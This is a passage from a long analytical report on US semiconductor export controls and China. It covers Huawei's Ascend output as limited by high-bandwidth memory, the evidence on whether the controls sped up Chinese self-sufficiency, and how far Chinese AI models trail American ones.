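SMIC can probably make more Ascend logic dies than Huawei can use, because each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China produces very little of it. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM. Beijing seems to see the same bottleneck, since in trade talks that year it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or orders at TSMC.

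### Why HBM is hard to make

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already sells ordinary memory (DRAM) that is only a couple of years behind that of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Turning DRAM into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder. The factory has to etch deep vertical holes through each wafer and fill them with copper to carry signals between layers. Then it has to grind the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cut it into dies and stack eight or twelve of them in precise alignment.

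A single bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeds 97 percent of the time, 78 percent of eight-layer stacks and 69 percent of twelve-layer stacks work. If each layer succeeds 90 percent of the time, those shares fall to 43 and 28 percent. Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

Export controls have slowed CXMT less than they might have. The company expected to be added to the Entity List in 2024 and stockpiled years' worth of tools, but BIS left it off. Patel and colleagues add that CXMT could still buy leading etching machines from Japan, and that older bonding machines can replace the restricted ones at little extra cost. But in late 2025 CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM.

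### Thirteen million foreign stacks

Huawei relied on foreign memory in 2025. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese firms obtained from abroad, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which had failed to win orders for Western accelerators. Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month between 2 December 2024, when the US announced the HBM controls, and the deadline for full compliance. Huawei's 910C accelerator needs eight stacks, so that month's shipments could equip about 875,000 of them, more than Huawei made in 2025.

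Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 45 million gigabytes of this memory left at the start of 2026, which would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, or 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes per stack. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million gigabytes, if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging.

Smuggled memory also added to the supply. Patel and colleagues reported that two companies, CoAsia and Faraday, had supplied China with non-working chips with HBM attached. Epoch AI estimates the volume from unusual jumps in the two companies' monthly revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. By its estimate, the memory smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile for Huawei to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, when the stockpile should run out.

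### The 1.5 million chips of 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up how many chips each source of memory can support. The table's approximate compute figures are the number of chips multiplied by each chip's rated performance.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
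| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Half of these chips, the 950PRs, contain no HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. It has the same logic dies as the 950DT but reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second instead of 4. Huawei sells it mainly for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each number the chip reads from memory, so slow memory does less harm. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for chips that generate the answer, a stage that depends much more on bandwidth.

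Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the compute of 23 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia would ship about four times as many chips as Huawei, with six to seven times as much compute per chip on average, giving it about 25 times as much compute in total.

The estimate for Huawei may be too high. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (金角财经, 2026) reported in October that only small numbers of the 950PR had reached the market, and that Huawei was still testing large 950DT systems and expected to supply them in volume around the end of the year or early in 2027. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If all the 950DTs slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 720,000 H100e. If Huawei also made only half the expected 950PRs, its output would be about 530,000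 H100e, or 2.3 percent of Nvidia's.

The 910C figures look more reliable. In September Huawei said that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the standard 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 chips in total.

### With Chinese memory alone

Huawei cannot count on smuggled HBM or refill its stockpile, so Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT processed 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will process 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC makes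 a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, before most of the year's growth in capacity. Accounting for this delay and the gradual increase in capacity cuts the estimate for 2026 by three quarters.

The gap with Nvidia is the product of two ratios:

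gap in compute = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute out of each gigabyte, which makes the compute gap nearly 200 times. This is much larger than the 25-fold gap because Chinese HBM supports only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, and including the rest raises Huawei's compute about sevenfold.

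If Huawei lost its stockpile of foreign memory, CXMT could still make memory for the 950PR, so Huawei would not fall all the way back to the larger gap. Without any foreign memory, Huawei would produce about 500,000 H100e in 2026, and Nvidia would produce 46 times as much.

If Huawei relies on Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and to get about 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Nvidia would then have about 100 times as much compute, with nearly 100 million H100 equivalents to Huawei's just under one million. CXMT's growth closes much of the memory gap, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's.

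Part of that change comes from Huawei's own designs. The smaller version of the 950DT, which Epoch AI assumes for 2026, has 96 gigabytes of memory and half the H100's arithmetic speed. The Ascend 960 has 288 gigabytes and about the H100's full speed. Huawei would therefore need about 285 gigabytes for each H100e, up from about 190. The extra memory is a sensible choice for running large models, but with it, twelve times as much memory yields only eight times as much compute.

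The factor of 9 is the least certain number in the calculation. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 gigabytes of HBM, but early reports said a terabyte. Since Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output from its HBM supply, a terabyte per chip would cut that estimate to roughly a quarter and the total gap to about 25 times. More recent reports make a terabyte unlikely. Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce for everyone.

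### A narrower gap in bandwidth

Nvidia's lead over Huawei is smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, because bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. With all of Huawei's memory sources included, the 2026 gap would be about 18-fold in bandwidth, compared with 25-fold in arithmetic. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI puts the bandwidth gap at 71-fold in 2026 and 32-fold in 2028.

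### More smuggling, or more factories

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

A faster expansion of Chinese DRAM production would matter more in the long run. In an optimistic scenario, Chinese companies process two million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, so the controls would still keep China far behind in relative terms. But it is more than half of Nvidia's output in 2026, so HBM controls would have done much less to keep China below a fixed amount of compute.

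### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 910C chips across 16 racks. Its arithmetic speed is about 300 H100e, against roughly 180 for Nvidia's Blackwell rack. Any chip in the CloudMatrix can send data to any other at 400 gigabytes a second, even when all of them are sending at once, but this is less than half the speed inside Nvidia's rack.

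Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, cannot maintain full speed between all its chips. Due in late 2026, it will connect up to 8,192 chips, with 64 in each rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods joined by another layer of switches. Each chip can send a terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published figures showing how fast distant chips can exchange data.

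A full SuperPoD provides about 4,100 H100e of compute, the same as 23 Blackwell racks, but its processors fill 128 racks. It also needs more switches and optical parts, which use power and can fail.

How much the network slows Huawei's systems depends on the workload. Many large models consist of separate parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Huawei can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip holds less of the model. The chips then exchange many small messages, so low latency matters more than high bandwidth. Training is harder to arrange this way when large amounts of data have to cross the whole system.

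Huawei has cut the planned size of its next SuperPoD from 15,488 Ascend 960s to 4,096, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026). That lowers the system's arithmetic speed from about 15,000 H100e to 4,100, no faster than the 950 version. SETN cites experts who attribute the cut to shortages of manufacturing capacity and HBM. A smaller system is also easier to build and keep running, so the change is only weak evidence of a shortage.

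Linking several SuperPoDs into a cluster can make a large training run possible, but it does not add to the total supply of chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei will soon be able to link as many as 100,000 chips. A cluster of that size using 950DTs would have about 50,000 H100e, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month if it ran as efficiently as a cluster of H100s. It would also use almost a third of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

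### What software takes back

Programmers use Huawei's chips through CANN, software that is less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips more for running finished models.

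Nobody has published the measurements needed to correct the compute figures precisely. If Ascend chips reached 30 percent of their peak speed on work where Nvidia's reached 40 percent, for example, the 2026 gap would grow from 25 times to about 33 times.

Huawei's software is improving. The company has made CANN open source and gave the 950 hardware support for the programming style that CUDA uses. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released tools that let developers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Ascend chips. Developers still have to tune and test their models on the new hardware, as 金角财经 points out, but they have less code to rewrite. DeepSeek also plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which would give Huawei a demanding customer to help it find faults.

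### How earlier forecasts compare

Forecasts made in 2025 for Huawei's 2026 output were much lower. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends, and that CXMT could supply only about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, that is up to about 800,000 accelerators.

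Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed around slower memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. They also expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. The two forecasts for chips using Chinese HBM are close, at 250,000 to 300,000 and 240,000. This agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT.

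### Huawei's claims

Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, judging by the data Huawei could collect. Huawei published neither the market shares nor its method. The claim is plausible, since Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is far larger than Nvidia's known legal sales in China and nearly twice Epoch's estimate of the compute smuggled into China in 2025. But even if Huawei leads in China, where Nvidia can hardly sell, it produces less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia does worldwide.

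Xu also said that Huawei was far from meeting Chinese demand and had no plans for a broad expansion abroad. He urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. Rising prices support his claim that supply falls short. According to a Reuters report cited by 金角财经, quoted prices for the 950DT had risen 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), largely because of the cost of HBM. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT would match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At $35,000, it offers little more than half the B300's bandwidth per dollar.

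Huawei's roadmap promises quick improvement. The table uses specifications from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, with the new date for the 960DT.

| Chip | Due | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 |
| 960DT | Early 2027, moved up from late 2027 | 1 | 288 | 9.6 |
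| 970 | Late 2028 | 2 | 288 | 14.4 |

Even if Huawei keeps to these dates, the 970 will only come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Launching the 960DT early may not raise total output. The 960DT needs three times as much memory as the 96-gigabyte 950DT but is only twice as fast at arithmetic. As long as HBM limits production, a given supply of it would yield a third less compute in the newer chip.

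### Figures that would show the model wrong

Huawei's 910C production in 2027 will test Epoch AI's estimate of the stockpile of old Samsung memory. Production should nearly stop once that memory runs out. If Huawei still ships several hundred thousand 910Cs, either the stockpile was larger than Epoch AI thinks or smugglers have found a new supply.

Huawei says it designed the 950DT's memory itself but has not named the manufacturer, which a teardown could reveal. If the dies come from CXMT and Huawei is shipping the chip by the hundred thousand, that would support the forecast of fast Chinese growth, while Korean dies would mean that Huawei still depends on leaks. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 is too high if CXMT is processing far fewer than 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027, and too low if CXMT has already reached 100,000.

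Huawei could also get around the limit by making more chips without HBM. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has split the 960 into two versions. If one of them uses slower memory and sells as well as Epoch AI expects the 950PR to, it alone could add about 750,000 H100e a year, nearly doubling the forecast for 2028.

Epoch AI's model would be wrong, by its own ranges for total output, if Huawei made more than 6 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026 (about 1.4 million H100 equivalents). It would also be wrong if Huawei passed 5 percent in any year through 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

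## Did the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

Chinese chip factories buy far more Chinese machines than they did in 2019, and Chinese companies buy far more Huawei chips. The controls may have caused much of this increase or very little, and it is hard to tell which because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead in either direction. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says China's chip output fell 9.8 percent in 2022 after the controls began. But the broad controls started that October, so they applied for less than three months of the year. Lockdowns and a worldwide slump in electronics sales probably mattered more. Growth after the controls is just as hard to interpret. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points to solar panels and electric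 cars, two industries in which China rose without export controls. Its chip industry might also have grown quickly without them.

Self-sufficiency is also usually measured as a share, so it can rise without any growth in production. Suppose a country uses 100 chips a year and makes 10 of them. If a ban cuts its imports from 90 to 10, its self-sufficiency rises from 10 to 50 percent, even though it still makes only 10 chips. It therefore helps to look separately at effort (the money, engineers and orders going into Chinese chips), the capability of Chinese factories, and the volume they produce.

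### Plans older than the controls

China set up its first national chip fund, the "Big Fund", in 2014 with roughly $20 billion, and launched the industrial programme Made in China 2025 a year later. A second fund of nearly $30 billion came in 2019, and a third of $47.5 billion in May 2024, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. CSIS's paper on localisation puts all public funding so far at about $150 billion, nearly three times what the 2022 US CHIPS Act authorised for the American industry.

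Beijing wanted Chinese suppliers to meet 70 percent of the country's demand for chips by the end of 2025, but they met about 30 percent. The localisation paper attributes the shortfall partly to Chinese customers, who preferred better foreign products and resisted government pressure to switch. It argues that the controls gave those customers a reason to switch, which subsidies had never done.

The growing funds don't prove that the controls raised spending, because only the first clearly predates American pressure, and a single fund can't establish an earlier trend. October 2022 isn't a clean starting point either. Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018 and listed Huawei a year later. According to CSIS's 2023 report on Huawei's phone chip, these shocks turned chip self-sufficiency from an industrial goal into a top national security priority. By May 2021, the memory maker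 YMTC had reportedly had more than 800 people working full-time for two years to remove American suppliers from its supply chain. A study that treats 2021 as a year without controls would count that work as normal behaviour.

### Orders move to Chinese suppliers

A toolmaker improves its machines by running them on real production lines and fixing what goes wrong. Before the controls, Chinese factories had little reason to let Chinese toolmakers do this, because a faulty machine could ruin wafers and proven American machines were available. Once the factories feared losing their American suppliers, they had more reason to test Chinese machines as possible replacements.

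Market shares fit this account. CSIS reports that Chinese companies supplied 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. They now supply 40 percent of the equipment for etching and depositing thin films. Foreign toolmakers' sales in China also grew strongly between 2022 and 2024, so Chinese firms at first gained share without driving foreign firms out. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China would have grown much faster if Chinese chipmakers had not been designing their factories to avoid American equipment.

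The government also reorganised the effort. In March 2023 it reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers Naura and AMEC at the centre of a new self-reliance programme, with Huawei effectively in charge. Huawei was well suited to the role because it designs chips, needs factories to make them, and knows which machines those factories lack. Under earlier programmes, the state could pay a toolmaker to develop a machine but found it harder to make a chipmaker buy it.

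Chinese AI chip designers gained orders too. The research firm TrendForce expects them to take half of the Chinese market in 2026. Jensen Huang has said Nvidia had nearly 95 percent of that market around 2021. At least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E.

These shares exaggerate China's independence, however. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese designers had supplied about half of the compute in China by the end of 2025, but the share falls to 22 percent if Huawei's 910C, which uses Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, isn't counted as Chinese.

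Beijing's own policies also shifted orders to Chinese suppliers. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200, and it reportedly planned to cap how many advanced AI chips companies may import. In 2024 it reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, including many that Washington does not restrict. Beijing might have protected Chinese suppliers anyway, as it had in other industries. But the timing suggests that the controls made it more willing to force inferior products on its own companies. The controls probably changed the speed and intensity of the policy more than its direction.

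### What economists have measured

Several economists have tried to estimate the effects of export controls by comparing how affected firms and similar unaffected firms changed over the same years. None of the studies below isolates the effect of the October 2022 chip rules on Chinese firms, but they show how companies respond when they lose American suppliers.

The best evidence that controls speed up self-sufficiency comes from a 2007 rule in which BIS restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that imported the restricted products with those that imported only the dropped ones. The affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by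 nearly 90 percent. Their research spending rose by 49 percent relative to the comparison group, and their patent applications by 41 percent.

Their Chinese suppliers responded even more strongly. The suppliers' patent applications related to the restricted products more than quadrupled, but from a low base, and the share of suppliers that filed any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. BIS considered products' military value and whether China could get them elsewhere when it decided which to drop, so the two groups of importers may have differed in other ways. Many of the 2007 products were also much easier to replace than an EUV machine.

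Studies of the Entity List give less support to the argument that the controls sped up self-sufficiency. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched listed firms with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent when frequently cited patents counted for more. The entire decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Chinese firms in fields that supply technology to the listed firms' fields patented slightly more. Both studies find more innovation among domestic suppliers but disagree about the firms that lost access.

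*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found that between 2015 and 2022, listed firms' assets shrank while their research spending did not change significantly. The fall in assets could explain why some earlier research found that listed firms spent more on research relative to their assets, even if they did no additional research. The firms under the strictest licensing policy received more government subsidies.

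Huawei's research spending kept growing under the controls, but the growth did not speed up. Spending rose 23 percent, from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019 to 161.5 billion in 2022, while the controls were badly hurting the company's phone business. That rise is easy to misread as an acceleration, but spending had grown 70 percent in the three years before 2018.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, followed 149 listed firms and estimated that listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. They found no significant effect on solvency, but their sample leaves out firms that stopped reporting soon after listing. The data also don't capture business that moves to other companies, which is a loss for the listed firm but not necessarily for China. Huawei, for instance, sold most of its consumer phone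 business to a new company, Honor, and sold a server business as well.

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers were added to BIS lists. The American companies' revenue fell 8.6 percent, their operating profit 25 percent and their employment 7.1 percent compared with similar exporters. Together they lost about $130 billion in stock market value. They did not find replacement customers within three years, but the Chinese firms found replacement suppliers, mostly in China. The total number of suppliers per targeted Chinese firm hardly changed.

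Lost American sales can help Chinese suppliers, but companies in other countries benefit too. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) modelled a complete break in the chip trade between the United States and China. In the model, American companies lost $77 billion in sales in the first year. Chinese companies gained only $9 billion of that, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies gained $62 billion. The actual controls are much narrower, and allied governments have joined some of them. The model suggests that the more allies join, the more of the lost business is left for Chinese firms, because buyers have fewer other suppliers to choose from.

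American chip companies have not visibly cut research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined thirty American and allied chip companies and found no harm. Those affected by the 2022 controls spent 68 percent more on research in the two years after the rules than in the two years before, while the others spent 27 percent more. But the affected companies also profited most from the AI boom, so the comparison shows only that the boom outweighed any harm from the controls.

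### Better chips, made with foreign machines

More effort leads to self-sufficiency only if Chinese factories can make good chips with Chinese equipment. The best-known argument that the controls held them back concerns an EUV machine that SMIC ordered but never received. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller imagines that ASML had delivered it in 2019. He argues that SMIC would probably have bought many more and expanded rapidly with Beijing's money. Western competitors would have invested less because they expected SMIC to push down prices. SMIC would then have passed Samsung and Intel to become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. Better tools would also have helped CXMT make high-bandwidth memory.

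Without the controls, SMIC would very likely be making better chips today, but it is much less certain that it would be in second place. CSIS's industry sources said in 2023 that ASML had been ready to ship EUV machines to China and that SMIC had planned to develop its process with IMEC, a leading Belgian research centre. With EUV, SMIC would also have avoided most of the multipatterning that now lowers its yields. But having the machines is not enough to become a leader. Samsung and Intel both have EUV and have struggled to keep up with TSMC, and SMIC was well behind all three in 2019.

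Miller's scenario also depends on which controls one removes. If the United States had imposed none, Huawei could have stayed with TSMC, whose factories were better than SMIC's. SMIC would have had EUV machines but might have lacked its most important customer for advanced chips. SMIC's rise would be more plausible if the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC but let SMIC buy whatever machines it wanted.

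The market for older chips gives some idea of how China might have done without the controls, because Chinese factories could buy most of the machines they needed. According to CSIS, China's capacity to make these chips grew four times as fast as global demand between 2014 and 2025 and now accounts for about half of the world total. Older chips are easier to make, so China would not necessarily have done as well in advanced ones. But this growth supports Miller's view that money and access to machines can make China a very large producer.

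Those factories also relied heavily on foreign equipment. If SMIC had been free to buy the best American, Dutch and Japanese machines, Naura and AMEC would have had a harder time selling theirs. The tool restrictions therefore probably slowed China's chipmakers while helping its toolmakers. As a result, the controls tend to look successful if self-sufficiency is measured by advanced chips, but counterproductive if it is measured by machines.

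So far, the toolmakers have succeeded mostly in easier work. CSIS thinks their gains probably come from older chips, and its main example is Naura's 60 percent share of one type of furnace on SMIC's 28nm lines. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* says China has matched foreign equipment only in simpler tasks such as packaging and testing, and still depends on stockpiled imports for lithography. In 2023, industry experts told CSIS that all Chinese toolmakers together could produce less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment a 7nm factory needs. That estimate is three years old and may now be too low.

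SMIC's best chips therefore reflect the foreign machines it managed to buy more than Chinese independence. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) cites estimates that SMIC's "5nm" process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. The process is closer to 7nm, but the high cost is believable. SMIC can accept it because customers such as Huawei are willing to pay. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) concludes that the controls slowed China but that older foreign equipment is helping it narrow the gap.

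CSIS's localisation paper goes further, arguing that the controls have done more to encourage genuine Chinese innovation than decades of industrial policy. Its examples include an optical chip from a Shanghai university and the EUV prototype in Shenzhen. Both are impressive research, but neither shows that a factory can already make advanced chips without foreign machines.

### How many chips China would have had

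The controls almost certainly reduced the total compute available to Chinese companies. If Chinese buyers had kept their 20 to 25 percent share of Nvidia's sales, they would get 4.6 to 5.8 million H100e in 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's forecast. That is at least as many as the 4.0 to 4.6 million that Chinese companies will probably have in total at the end of 2026, including smuggled and rented chips. They might not have bought that many, since American companies would have competed for the same limited supply, but even half that number would far exceed what Huawei can make.

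The effect on the number of Chinese AI chips is less clear, because the bans on Nvidia's chips tend to raise it while the bans on Huawei's supplies tend to lower it. As a rough benchmark, Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026. To sell that much alongside 4.6 to 5.8 million H100e from Nvidia, Huawei would need 13 to 16 percent of the market. In 2021, all of Nvidia's competitors in China together had little more than 5 percent, which would amount to only about 240,000 to 300,000 H100e in 2026.

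So the controls increased the number of Chinese AI chips if Huawei would otherwise have remained a minor competitor, but reduced the number if Huawei would have used TSMC's best processes and Korean memory to triple that share. The second outcome is quite possible, since Huawei was among the first companies to order 5nm chips from TSMC, but it would still have required most Chinese developers to give up Nvidia's software.

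Since Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, every restriction that reduces its supply of memory or working dies also reduces its sales. AI Frontiers also found almost no Huawei AI infrastructure abroad in mid-2025. The only known deal, for 3,000 Ascend chips in Malaysia, fell through after the Malaysian government retracted the announcement. The controls on Huawei's supplies have therefore limited the number of Chinese chips, even if the ban on its main competitor increased demand for them.

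Some of the extra effort has probably been wasted. Miller suggests that American controls may have convinced Chinese leaders that AI data centres were strategically important, and so led state-owned firms to buy chips they could not use well. He considers the evidence for this weak, but the explanation would fit the many poorly planned centres that local governments built.

Work on chipmaking equipment takes years to affect production. A toolmaker that won its first large orders in 2023 may not have a machine good enough for advanced chips until the end of the decade. The controls could therefore reduce China's chip output for ten years and still leave it with a stronger equipment industry than it would otherwise have had. A good early sign of this would be Chinese machines replacing foreign ones on SMIC's 7nm lines without lowering yields. Their share of China's whole equipment market is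 a weaker sign, because it could keep rising for years without that happening.

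## Has less compute meant weaker Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have far less compute than their American rivals, but estimates from 2026 put their best models only roughly three to eight months behind. If compute largely decides who leads in AI, either something else has made up most of the difference or the estimates understate the lag.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The strongest in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index of general ability was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days before 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and only about 52 days when it began selling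 access to the model on 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases something better, so it always looks smallest just after a big Chinese launch.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

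CAISI's tests of general ability also show longer lags than Raschka's. In the spring, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

| Measured by | Chinese model | Ability tested | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
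| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |

These lags are fairly typical of recent years. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The gap may have narrowed in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

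After Moonshot released the original Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up with the United States, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. When government testers had K3 attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

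All the lags in the table are measured from models that the public could use. American developers hold back some stronger models, so their real lead is longer. In CAISI's July tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use, scored 57 percent at writing software exploits. GPT-5.5, the better of the two public American models in that test, scored 41 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent.

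### How large the gap ought to be

Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and its Chinese rival MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If compute were all that mattered, the lag would be

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)

With a tenfold gap in compute, and compute growing 2.5-fold a year, Chinese developers would lag by two and a half years. Better methods shorten the lag because they let everyone reach the same ability with less compute. If new methods cut the compute needed to a third every year, and Chinese developers learned them immediately, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year and the lag would fall to 14 months.

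That is still longer than any estimate in the table. Chinese developers would need a further 2.6-fold saving that American developers don't share to be only eight months behind, and a sixfold saving to be three months behind. The formula is crude, but it indicates roughly how large a saving the explanations have to account for.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, was also surprised that the leading closed models had not pulled further ahead despite their compute advantage, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*.

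### DeepSeek and efficient training

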